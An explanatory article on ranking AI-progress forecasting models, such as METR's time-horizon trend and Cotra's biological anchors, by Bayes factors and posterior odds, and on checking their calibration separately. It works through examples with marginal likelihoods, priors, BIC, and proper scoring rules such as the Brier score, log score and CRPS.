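# Ranking AI forecasting models by posterior odds, and whether their absolute calibration must also be reported

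## What do models of AI progress forecast, and what does calibration mean?

A model of AI progress is a set of explicit assumptions used to forecast how capable future AI systems will be, or when they will reach some milestone, and to estimate how uncertain that forecast is. It is a statistical model, unlike a language model such as GPT-4, which is the kind of AI system being forecast. Several models of AI progress exist, and some of their forecasts differ by decades. The evidence can favour one model over the others without showing that its probabilities can be trusted.

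### Trend models and timeline models

A trend model is a formula for how a measure of AI capability changes over time, with stated uncertainty. The best-known one describes the time horizon, a measure of how long a software task an AI system can manage, which is tracked by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of AI systems released between 2019 and early 2025. The horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

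OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is six and a half doublings longer. If the curve continues at 207 days per doubling, models would reach that horizon at the end of 2028. At 166 days per doubling they would reach it in spring 2028, and at 240 days in summer 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a later and wider range, mid-2028 to mid-2031, presumably in part because o3 was above the long-run line they extrapolated from.

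A timeline model gives a probability distribution over the date of an AI milestone. The classic example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which forecasts transformative AI, meaning roughly AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra first used biological analogies to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. The estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, at the low end for what a human brain computes in a lifetime, to 10^52 for the whole of evolution. Cotra then weighted the analogies and estimated when a developer could afford each amount of computation, given trends in hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend. In a review of timeline models, the research group Epoch AI lists the result as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. These figures are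 now out of date, and Cotra's own median had moved to 2040 by 2022.

The two kinds of model overlap, because a trend and a threshold together give a date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that forecasts when the "Automated Coder" milestone will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons as an input. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

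### How METR estimates a time horizon

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty and not, as is often assumed, how long the system can work on its own. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon does not apply to all two-hour office work, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people whom METR times have little prior context for them.

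METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Picking out which of four file names is a shell script takes three seconds, while writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a trading simulation takes eight hours. The original suite had 170 tasks, with timings that add up to 2,529 hours of work, and the current one has 228. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the current tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

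AI systems then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Longer tasks go worse. To summarise how much worse, METR fits a logistic curve for each system:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the system completes a task of length $t$, $h$ is its 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is a slope that sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. Under this curve, a system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. This ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

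METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots each system's horizon against the day its developer announced it and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding, not a result forced by the method. The line starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds. After enlarging the task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days.

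The longest time horizons on the chart have since become harder to estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could set an upper bound on its horizon. METR now labels any estimate over 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

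### Likelihood, prior and posterior

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigned to the observed data, and METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ for each system to maximize this probability.

Suppose an AI system completes a 30-minute task and a two-hour task but fails an eight-hour one. If its horizon is two hours and its slope is 1, the probabilities of those three results are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. Assuming the attempts are independent, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities, 0.32. If the horizon is 30 minutes, with the same slope, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.94, and the likelihood is about 0.09. The results are about 3.4 times as likely under the two-hour horizon.

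Turning that factor into the probability that the horizon is two hours requires a prior, the probability given to each possibility before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior, the probability after seeing the data. Someone who considers only the two horizons and starts with even odds ends at 77% for two hours, while someone who starts at 10% ends at 27%. The same arithmetic applies to whole models of AI progress, where the factor by which the data shift the odds is called the Bayes factor.

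The 77% in that example is a share of belief divided between the only two candidates considered. The shares add up to 100% even if the true horizon is one minute.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days they gave a 20% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. A single day can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, since a dry day after a 70% forecast is not unusual. But if it rained on only 45 of a hundred days with a 70% forecast, that would be strong evidence that the forecaster's 70% forecasts are too high.

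Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. These forecasts lack sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. A sharp forecast of a yes-or-no event is close to 0 or 1, and a sharp forecast of a date puts most of its probability on a few years. Cotra's distribution is far from sharp, with a tenth of its probability before 2031 and more than a tenth after 2100. Sharpness can be assessed before the outcome is known because it depends only on the forecast, so a very sharp forecast may still be badly wrong.

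METR's data show the difference. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% for every one of these tasks would be roughly right on average. Someone who knew the tasks well could have been nearly certain about two thirds of them and been just as well calibrated.

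### Which model is better, and can anyone rely on it?

Determining which of several models the evidence supports is a relative assessment, while checking whether a single model's stated probabilities match what happens is an absolute one.

Suppose a commuter has two phone apps that give the chance each morning that the bus will be on time. One always shows 60% and the other always shows 90%. Over 20 mornings, the bus is on time six times. The data overwhelmingly favour the 60% app, whose forecasts gave this record a probability about 24 million times higher than the other app's did. But the commuter still shouldn't plan around a 60% chance, because the bus was on time on only 30% of mornings. If 60% were right, a count of six or fewer out of 20 would occur less than 1% of the time. Another month of the same service would strengthen the evidence that the 60% app is better than the 90% app,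 and also the evidence that 60% is too high.

Epoch AI's review of timeline models gave them weights that show their relative credibility but not their absolute credibility. Staff members estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and methods were essentially accurate, and Epoch AI normalised the answers so that the weights summed to one. Cotra's model received the highest weight, 0.50, followed by Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model at 0.28. Davidson's model starts from a prior about how hard AI would be to develop and updates it on the years of research that have passed without success. Normalising makes the weights easy to compare and average, but a colleague who thought every model ten times less credible would have produced the same weights. Epoch AI acknowledged this by describing the numbers as a rough guide to "relative trustworthiness".

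A model can rank well against its alternatives and still be overconfident, even when data are plentiful. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) compared its logistic curve with alternatives by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. A version with one common slope for all AI systems did best, and the original curve was among several that did nearly as well. But the original curve is overconfident about very short tasks, because it predicts almost certain success and AI systems occasionally fail them.

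### Why AI timelines are hard on both counts

METR's success curves are based on thousands of attempts, enough to rank the curves and to compare their probabilities with actual success rates. The trend across release dates is based on a couple of dozen AI systems. Until transformative AI arrives, the only direct evidence for judging a forecast of its arrival date is that it has not arrived yet.

The figures in Epoch AI's table show that this evidence is weak. Cotra's model gave a 92% probability that transformative AI would not arrive by 2030, and Davidson's gave 94%. These likelihoods are almost equal, so if it does not arrive by then, a reader's preference between the models should hardly change. Waiting until 2050 would help only a little. The probabilities of no arrival by then were 53% and 89%, a factor of 1.7 in Davidson's favour, or half of what three task attempts supplied in the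 example above. Arrival by 2030 would favour Cotra's model by 8 to 6. It would also count against both models, because both gave it a low probability, but the ratio would not show this.

Forecasters also rely on the same data. METR tests all the AI systems on its chart on the same tasks, so if the tasks of a certain length happen to be easy, every horizon will be too long. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, likewise found the doubling time far steadier than the horizons. But the horizon itself also matters for a timeline model, because the forecast date depends on how far the current horizon is from some threshold. Several models that take the chart as input would inherit the same error, so their agreement would be poor evidence that any of them is right. Counting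 successes has the same weakness, because ten forecasts that fail for one common reason are closer to one failure than to ten.

Another difficulty is that a milestone happens only once. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it more likely than not that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027, while the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50%. Suppose their forecasts were 60% and 45%. If the milestone arrives in 2027, the odds shift by a factor of 4/3 towards the first forecaster; if it doesn't, they shift by about as much towards the second. Neither outcome would show whether 60% was well calibrated, because a 60% forecast is compatible with both.

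The usual solution to this problem is to pool a forecaster's answers to many different questions and count the results across all of them. This is of limited help for AI timelines because the definitions of the milestone differ from report to report, as Epoch AI cautioned, and most of the questions that have resolved are short-term ones. Metaculus, a platform that aggregates its users' forecasts, had a strong overall record when Epoch AI wrote its review, but it was unclear how accurately those users could forecast AI decades ahead.

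## How do posterior odds rank two forecasting models?

A handful of outcomes can be enough to rank two models, even when it is far too few to check the calibration of either. The ranking applies Bayes' theorem to each model and divides one posterior probability by the other, which cancels the hardest term to compute, the overall probability of the outcomes.

### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

For a model $A$ and data $D$, Bayes' theorem states that

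$$P(A \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(D)}$$

$P(A)$ is the prior probability of the model, $P(D \mid A)$ is its likelihood, and $P(D)$ is the probability of the data averaged over every model that might be true. Nobody can list every possible model of AI progress, so nobody can calculate $P(D)$. But the same $P(D)$ appears in the equation for a rival model $B$, and dividing one equation by the other cancels it:

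$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid B)}{P(D \mid A)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace the name "Bayes factor" to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the method to Alan Turing as well as to Harold Jeffreys. Because the overall probability of the data cancels out of the ratio, the odds between $A$ and $B$ stay the same even if a third model would have predicted the data far better.

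As a rough guide, Kass and Raftery treat a Bayes factor below 3 as hardly worth mentioning, 3 to 20 as positive evidence, 20 to 150 as strong and anything higher as very strong. These labels describe only the strength of the evidence, and the posterior odds also depend on the prior odds. If someone gave $B$ a 1% chance, a factor of 20 in favour of $B$ would raise that chance to only 17%. Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, point out that anyone who chooses the more likely model from the Bayes factor alone has assumed even prior odds, usually without saying so.

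### Two models and three AI systems

Suppose two trend models forecast the time horizons of three future AI systems. The forecasts are base-2 logarithms of the horizon in minutes, so one unit is one doubling. Model A predicts 3, 4 and 5, or 8, 16 and 32 minutes. Model B predicts 3.5, 5 and 7, or about 11, 32 and 128 minutes, so the growth it predicts speeds up. Both models have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two thirds of the probability within a factor of 1.4 of each forecast. The observed values turn out to be 5, 6.5 and 8, or about 32, 91 and 256 minutes.

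Under a normal distribution, the likelihood of each observation is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $z$ is the standardised error, meaning the error divided by $\sigma$. Model A missed the first system by 2 units, which is four standard deviations, so its squared standardised error is 16. Both models have the same $\sigma$, so the fraction in front cancels from the Bayes factor and only the squared errors matter.

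| System | Observed | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's squared error | B's squared error | Factor favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 16 | 9 | 33 |
| Second | 6.5 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 9 | 3,000 |
| Third | 8 | 5 | 7 | 36 | 4 | 8.9 million |
| Total | | | | 77 | 22 | 9 × 10^11 |

The natural logarithm of the Bayes factor is half the difference between 77 and 22, or 27.5. With even prior odds, the posterior odds are therefore about 900 billion to 1 in favour of B. Even with prior odds of a million to 1 in favour of A, the posterior odds would be almost 900,000 to 1 in favour of B.

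B's higher rank is more secure than the size of the Bayes factor. If both models had a standard deviation of 1, the same forecasts and outcomes would give a Bayes factor of about 970, which still favors B but is almost a billion times smaller. Measuring how well B forecasts by its own standard requires a different test.

### The marginal likelihood and its penalty for flexibility

Models A and B are unusual in having no unknown parameters. An exponential trend model normally leaves the doubling time open, and each possible doubling time gives the data a different likelihood. To get a single number for the whole model, a Bayesian puts a prior distribution on the unknown parameters and averages over it. The result is the marginal likelihood:

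$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of model $M$, and $p(\theta \mid M)$ is their prior. Each value of $\theta$ contributes its likelihood, weighted by this prior. If we compared the models only at their best-fitting parameter values, a model with an extra parameter could never rank below the special case without it, because it can always fit at least as well.

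Campbell and Gustafson compare two models of a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100 flips. The first is that the coin is fair, and the second is that its probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The fair-coin model gives 60 heads a probability of 0.0108. The flexible model includes a coin with a 60% chance of heads, which gives this count a probability of 0.081. But it also includes coins with a 10% or a 95% chance of heads, for which the result is next to impossible, and the average over all of them is 0.0099. The Bayes factor for the flexible model over the fair-coin model is 0.913, so the data very slightly favour the fair coin.

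The 0.0099 is 1/101, because the flexible model spreads its probability evenly over the 101 possible counts of heads, from 0 to 100. This spreading causes the penalty, because a model's probabilities for all possible data sets must sum to 1, and a model that spreads them over many outcomes has less to give each one. The penalty doesn't always decide the result. With 50 heads, the fair-coin model would win by 8 to 1, but with 70 heads it would lose by more than 400 to 1.

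*Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) gives an approximation that goes back to the physicist David MacKay. The marginal likelihood is roughly the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value, multiplied by an "Occam factor" for the spread of the prior. If the prior is uniform, the Occam factor is roughly the range of values that remain plausible after the data, divided by the range that the prior allowed. In the coin example, it is about 0.12. A trend model with a bend at an unknown date would receive a similar penalty for all the dates that the data rule out.

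### A Bayes factor as a record of predictions

The integral has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. The probability of a series of observations is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, M)$$

Each term on the right is a log score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next observation after updating on all the earlier ones. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called this way of judging models "prequential", short for "predictive sequential". The log Bayes factor is one model's total log score minus the other's. Kass and Raftery value this interpretation because it makes sense even if neither model is true.

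Three coin flips are enough to check the identity. Under the flexible model, the probability of heads on the next flip is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. If the coin lands heads, heads, tails, the model gives these results probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and their product is 1/12. The integral of $\theta^2(1-\theta)$ from 0 to 1 is also 1/12. If the coin lands heads, tails, heads, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the product is again 1/12. The fair-coin model gives both sequences a probability of 1/8.

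In the example with three AI systems, A's total log score is −39.2 and B's is −11.7, a gap of 27.5 as before. The odds in favour of B are 33 to 1 after the first system, almost 100,000 to 1 after the second, and 900 billion to 1 after the third.

Prequential scoring resembles cross-validation, in which an analyst hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest, as METR did with families of tasks. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that, unlike cross-validation, prequential scoring never uses the future to predict the past and predicts each outcome exactly once. But the two are closely connected. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the average cross-validation scores from hiding one observation, two observations, and so on up to all of them. They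 also proved that the log score is essentially the only score whose running total doesn't depend on the order of the data when that order carries no information.

The identity holds for any model, no matter when it was proposed, but the log scores record real predictions only if the model and its prior were written down before the data arrived. Someone who studies METR's chart in 2026 can propose a curve that bends where the data bend and calculate a "forecast" for every AI system since 2019. The curve may have a high marginal likelihood, even though the person who proposed it had already seen the results.

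### How much do the priors on parameters matter?

A reader who disagrees with the prior odds between two models can easily replace them. The priors on the models' parameters are harder to replace, because the Bayes factor is calculated using them.

METR's original doubling time had a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days, a range of 74 days. If an analyst had started with a uniform prior from 0 to 740 days, the Occam factor would be roughly 1/10. With a uniform prior from 0 to 7,400 days, it would be roughly 1/100. Widening the prior would barely change the estimated doubling time or the forecasts, but it would reduce the model's marginal likelihood by a factor of ten, and so also its posterior odds relative to any rival whose prior stayed the same.

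Fong and Holmes showed that changing the prior variance can reverse a ranking. They simulated 100 noisy observations from a straight line and compared three models: a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve. With a prior variance of 0.1 on the slope and curvature, the Bayes factor favoured the line over the constant by about 26 to 1. On the same data, with a variance of 10,000, it favoured the constant by about 7 to 1. This is an example of Bartlett's paradox, in which an analyst who chooses a very wide prior to be neutral ends up favouring the simpler model. An infinitely wide prior is worse still because the Bayes factor then depends on an arbitrary scaling constant, as Dawid and Musio explain in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014).

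The same effect can make a Bayes factor appear to contradict an ordinary estimate. In the coin example, the flexible model's 95% interval for the probability of heads is 0.502 to 0.691, which excludes 0.5, yet the Bayes factor slightly favours a fair coin. Campbell and Gustafson explain that the interval assumes the flexible model is correct, while the Bayes factor doesn't. Similarly, an analyst could add an acceleration parameter to the METR trend, find that its interval excludes zero, and still get a Bayes factor in favour of the plain exponential.

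Defenders of Bayes factors argue that a vague prior should lower a model's score, because it produces vague predictions and these should score worse than precise, correct ones. This argument is fair if the prior is a considered part of the model, but much weaker if someone picked the prior for convenience, expecting the data to outweigh it.

The first few terms of the prequential sum test almost nothing but the prior. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in their cross-validation version come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available data. They suggest training each model on part of the data and scoring it only on the rest. When they did this in their simulation, the straight line ranked first under every prior they tried. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) likewise concludes that the marginal likelihood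 is only peripherally related to how well a trained model will predict new data, and proposes a version conditional on earlier data as a partial remedy. Someone forecasting AI progress usually wants to know how well a model fitted to all the data so far will predict what comes next, so I think that choosing which predictions to score means choosing which question to answer. But the remedy uses up data, and with two dozen AI systems, training on a tenth of them would mean fitting a trend to two or three points.

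Whatever method analysts use, they can at least show how much the prior affects the result. Kass and Raftery recommend recalculating the Bayes factor under a range of priors, for example by halving or doubling the prior's standard deviation.

### What does BIC approximate?

Many analysts avoid choosing priors by using the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ observations, it is

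$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log p(D \mid \hat\theta, M) + d \log n$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting parameter value. Lower is better, and half the difference between two models' BICs is a rough approximation to the log Bayes factor between them. Each extra parameter therefore divides a model's odds by $\sqrt{n}$. With 24 AI systems, a superexponential trend with one more parameter than the exponential has to make the data about five times as likely, at its best fit, just to draw level.

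In the coin example, the data are 7.5 times as likely under the flexible model's best fit as under the fair coin. BIC divides this ratio by $\sqrt{100} = 10$, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.75, whereas the exact value is 0.913. Kass and Raftery note that BIC can remain wrong by a constant factor even in very large samples. It comes closest to the exact answer for a prior that contains about as much information as a single observation, so an analyst who uses BIC implicitly adopts such a prior.

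The choice of priors matters quite a lot for the METR trend. Dawid and Musio point out that in large samples, the term that grows with $n$ usually outweighs the effect of the priors when the models have different numbers of parameters. With 24 systems, however, that term is only 1.6 on the log scale for one extra parameter, while making a prior ten times wider carries a penalty of 2.3. Kass and Raftery's rough rule for a related approximation is that fewer than five observations per parameter is worrying and more than twenty is usually enough. A straight-line trend has three parameters (level, slope and the scatter around the line), so 24 systems provide eight observations per parameter.

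Even a thousand observations may not be enough for a complicated model. In *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, Navarro (2023) describes comparing models of human memory with approximations of this type, which sometimes rated a special case as more complex than the full model that contained it. Navarro still uses Bayes factors, but only when they understand the models and trust both the prior and the approximation.

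### How researchers check Bayes factor software

For most models nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software estimates it numerically. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025), in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation*, check such software on artificial data, where they know which model is the right one:

1. Pick one of the candidate models at random, according to their prior probabilities.
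2. Draw parameter values from that model's prior, and simulate a data set from them.
3. Run the software on the data and record the posterior probability it returns for each model.
4. Repeat this at least several hundred times, and check that the posterior probabilities are calibrated, with the model that really produced the data as the outcome.

Both R packages tested, bridgesampling and BayesFactor, passed the check. In tests with deliberate errors, the check quickly detected software that returned the inverse of the correct Bayes factor. An older check, which compares only the average posterior probability with the prior, missed this error completely. The newer check also detected a missing constant that made one model's marginal likelihood wrong by a factor of two. This mistake is realistic, since an earlier survey had found missing constants in 9 of 21 published models of a certain type.

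Software that ignores the data and always returns the prior probability of 50% passes this check, just as the forecaster who says "30%" every morning does. Modrák and colleagues therefore combine it with a more general method, simulation-based calibration. If the software is correct, the parameter value that generated a data set should look like a random draw from the posterior, so its rank among posterior draws should be equally likely to take any value. They can apply the same test to quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood. With a suitable quantity, the test catches software that ignores half the data, though this may take several hundred simulations.

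These checks test the computation rather than the models. Every artificial data set came from one of the candidates, with parameters drawn from that candidate's own prior, so correctly computed posterior probabilities had to be calibrated. METR's data did not come from any candidate model. Software that passed every check would still report odds of 900 billion to 1 for model B over model A, and the arithmetic would be right whatever process had produced the three horizons. Modrák and colleagues note that most of the theoretical advantages of Bayes factors require the true model to be among the candidates.

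### The case for reporting likelihoods

Posterior odds depend on the prior odds of whoever calculated them. Publishing the likelihood of the data under each model instead lets readers apply their own prior odds. For a model with unknown parameters, it is most useful to publish the likelihood function, which gives the likelihood for every value of the parameters, because readers can then choose their own priors over the parameters too. Someone publishing a timeline model can similarly publish the whole probability distribution over dates, not just the median, so that anyone can work out what probability the model gave to whatever happens.

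If two studies collected independent data, multiplying their likelihood functions gives the likelihood function for all the data. Their Bayes factors can't be combined this way when the models have unknown parameters. Suppose two people each flip the same coin 50 times and each get 30 heads. Each finds a Bayes factor of about 2.1 in favour of a fair coin, and the product is 4.6. But the combined data are 60 heads in 100 flips, for which the correct factor is only 1.1. The product is wrong because the second factor was calculated from the original prior instead of the prior updated on the first study's data. Two analysts who both use METR's chart should not multiply their likelihoods or their Bayes factors, because that would count the same AI systems twice.

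Another advantage of likelihood ratios is that they don't depend on when the researcher planned to stop. Suppose an AI system succeeds on its first five attempts at a task and fails on the sixth. A conventional significance test calculates how often a system with a 50% success rate would do at least this well. The result is 11% if the researcher had planned six attempts, but 3%, which many journals would call significant, if the researcher had planned to continue until the first failure. Under either plan, the data are 3.8 times as likely with a success rate of 75% as with one of 50%.

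Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof that this is true in general. If the decision to stop depends only on the results so far, then, given those results, the probability of stopping there is the same under both models and cancels from the ratio. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) adds that an analyst can use a Bayes factor without knowing the sampling plan. This helps with data on AI progress, because companies release systems on their own schedules and people tend to write about the trend just after something striking has happened. Stopping at such a moment doesn't bias the likelihoods, although leaving out systems that don't fit the trend does.

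Hendriksen and colleagues also describe limits to this protection. Some standard priors depend on the planned sample size or design, and Bayes factors that use them depend on the stopping rule. If a hypothesis with no unknown parameters is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks. If it has unknown parameters, this bound generally holds only on average over their prior, and the risk of a false alarm can be higher for some parameter values. Hendriksen and colleagues therefore advise caution in relying on Bayes factors when money or health is at stake.

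## What do scoring rules reward besides calibration?

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and its outcome into a number. The usual scoring rules measure both calibration and how much information the forecasts contain, so informative but badly calibrated forecasts can easily outscore perfectly calibrated ones that contain little information. A good score therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is well calibrated, even though, unlike a Bayes factor, it can be calculated for a single forecaster.

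### What makes a scoring rule proper?

On a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and evaluators average the score over many questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

As Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. A few lines of algebra show that it works. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$. They expect a penalty of

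$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only if $p = q$. The forecaster therefore expects the lowest penalty from reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between $p$ and $y$, someone who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%, isn't strictly proper either, because a forecast of 51% earns the same credit as one of 99%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that several studies of AI forecasters report accuracy, and advises using it only as a sanity check.

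### How much does a confident miss cost?

The log score is also strictly proper. With its sign reversed, it is a penalty like the Brier score, and the two can be compared on an event that happened:

| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave it 0.1% barely more than one who gave it 1%. The natural-log score adds about 2.3 to the penalty for each factor of ten by which the forecast probability is lower, and the penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite. Posterior odds share this feature because differences in total log score are log Bayes factors, so a model that gives 0% to even one event that happens is permanently eliminated.

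This severity is reasonable if the recorded outcome is certain to be correct, but harder to defend if it may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool decided how questions had resolved. If 2% of answers are flipped at random, an event with a true probability of 0.1% will be recorded as happening about 2.1% of the time. A forecaster will then get a better expected log score by saying 2.1% than by saying 0.1%.

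Forecasting platforms also differ in how they score their users. Metaculus uses the log score, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

### Scoring a forecast of a number or a date

Forecasts of AI progress often give a distribution over dates or time horizons, and the log score uses only the probability density at the value that occurred. It takes no account of whether the rest of the distribution was close to that value or far away. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does:

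$$\text{CRPS}(F, t) = \int \left(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}\right)^2 ds$$

Here $F(s)$ is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by date $s$, $t$ is the date on which it happens, and $\mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}$ is 1 from that date onwards and 0 before it. For each date, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will it have happened by then?" The CRPS adds up these scores over all dates, which gives a penalty in the same units as the forecast, here years.

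Suppose a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over the ten years from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037. If the event happens at the start of 2030, their CRPS is 1.2 years. Someone who had put all their probability on the start of 2032 would have a CRPS of two years, because for a single date the score is the size of the error.

If the event happens at the start of 2038 instead, the first forecaster's CRPS is 4.3 years. Another forecaster who spread their probability evenly over 2027 to 2029 has a CRPS of 9 years. Both get an infinite log penalty, so the log score can't distinguish a near miss from a distant one.

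### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate calibration from the other things that affect a Brier score. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, describe it as a comparison between three sets of forecasts. The first set is the forecaster's own. For the second, an evaluator groups the questions by stated probability and replaces each forecast with the frequency at which events in its group actually happened. The third set gives the overall base rate for every question. In symbols, for $N$ questions,

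$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - r)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where group $k$ has $n_k$ questions, a stated probability of $p_k$ and an observed frequency of $f_k$, and $r$ is the base rate.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. It is how much the score would improve if the forecasts were replaced with the observed frequencies. Resolution is how much better those frequencies score than the base rate, and it is high when the forecaster's groups have very different outcome frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

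Two forecasters answer a set of questions on which 30% of the events happen. Forecaster C assigns a probability of 30% every time. Forecaster D assigns a probability of 10% on 60% of the questions, and none of those events happen. On the other 40% of questions, D assigns a probability of 90%, and three quarters of the events happen.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
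| C | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

C is perfectly calibrated. D is miscalibrated in both groups, since events it assigned 10% never happen and events it assigned 90% happen 75% of the time. D's reliability, the penalty for miscalibration, is $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.015$. But D's forecasts separate the questions into groups with very different event rates, which gives a resolution of $0.6 \times 0.3^2 + 0.4 \times 0.45^2 = 0.135$, nine times its reliability. D's Brier score is less than half of C's.

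The Bayes factor also favours D, by about 2.6 trillion to 1 on 100 such questions. Yet a calibration check would reject D on the same data, because if the 10% forecasts were right and the questions independent, the chance of seeing no events in 60 questions would be about 0.2%.

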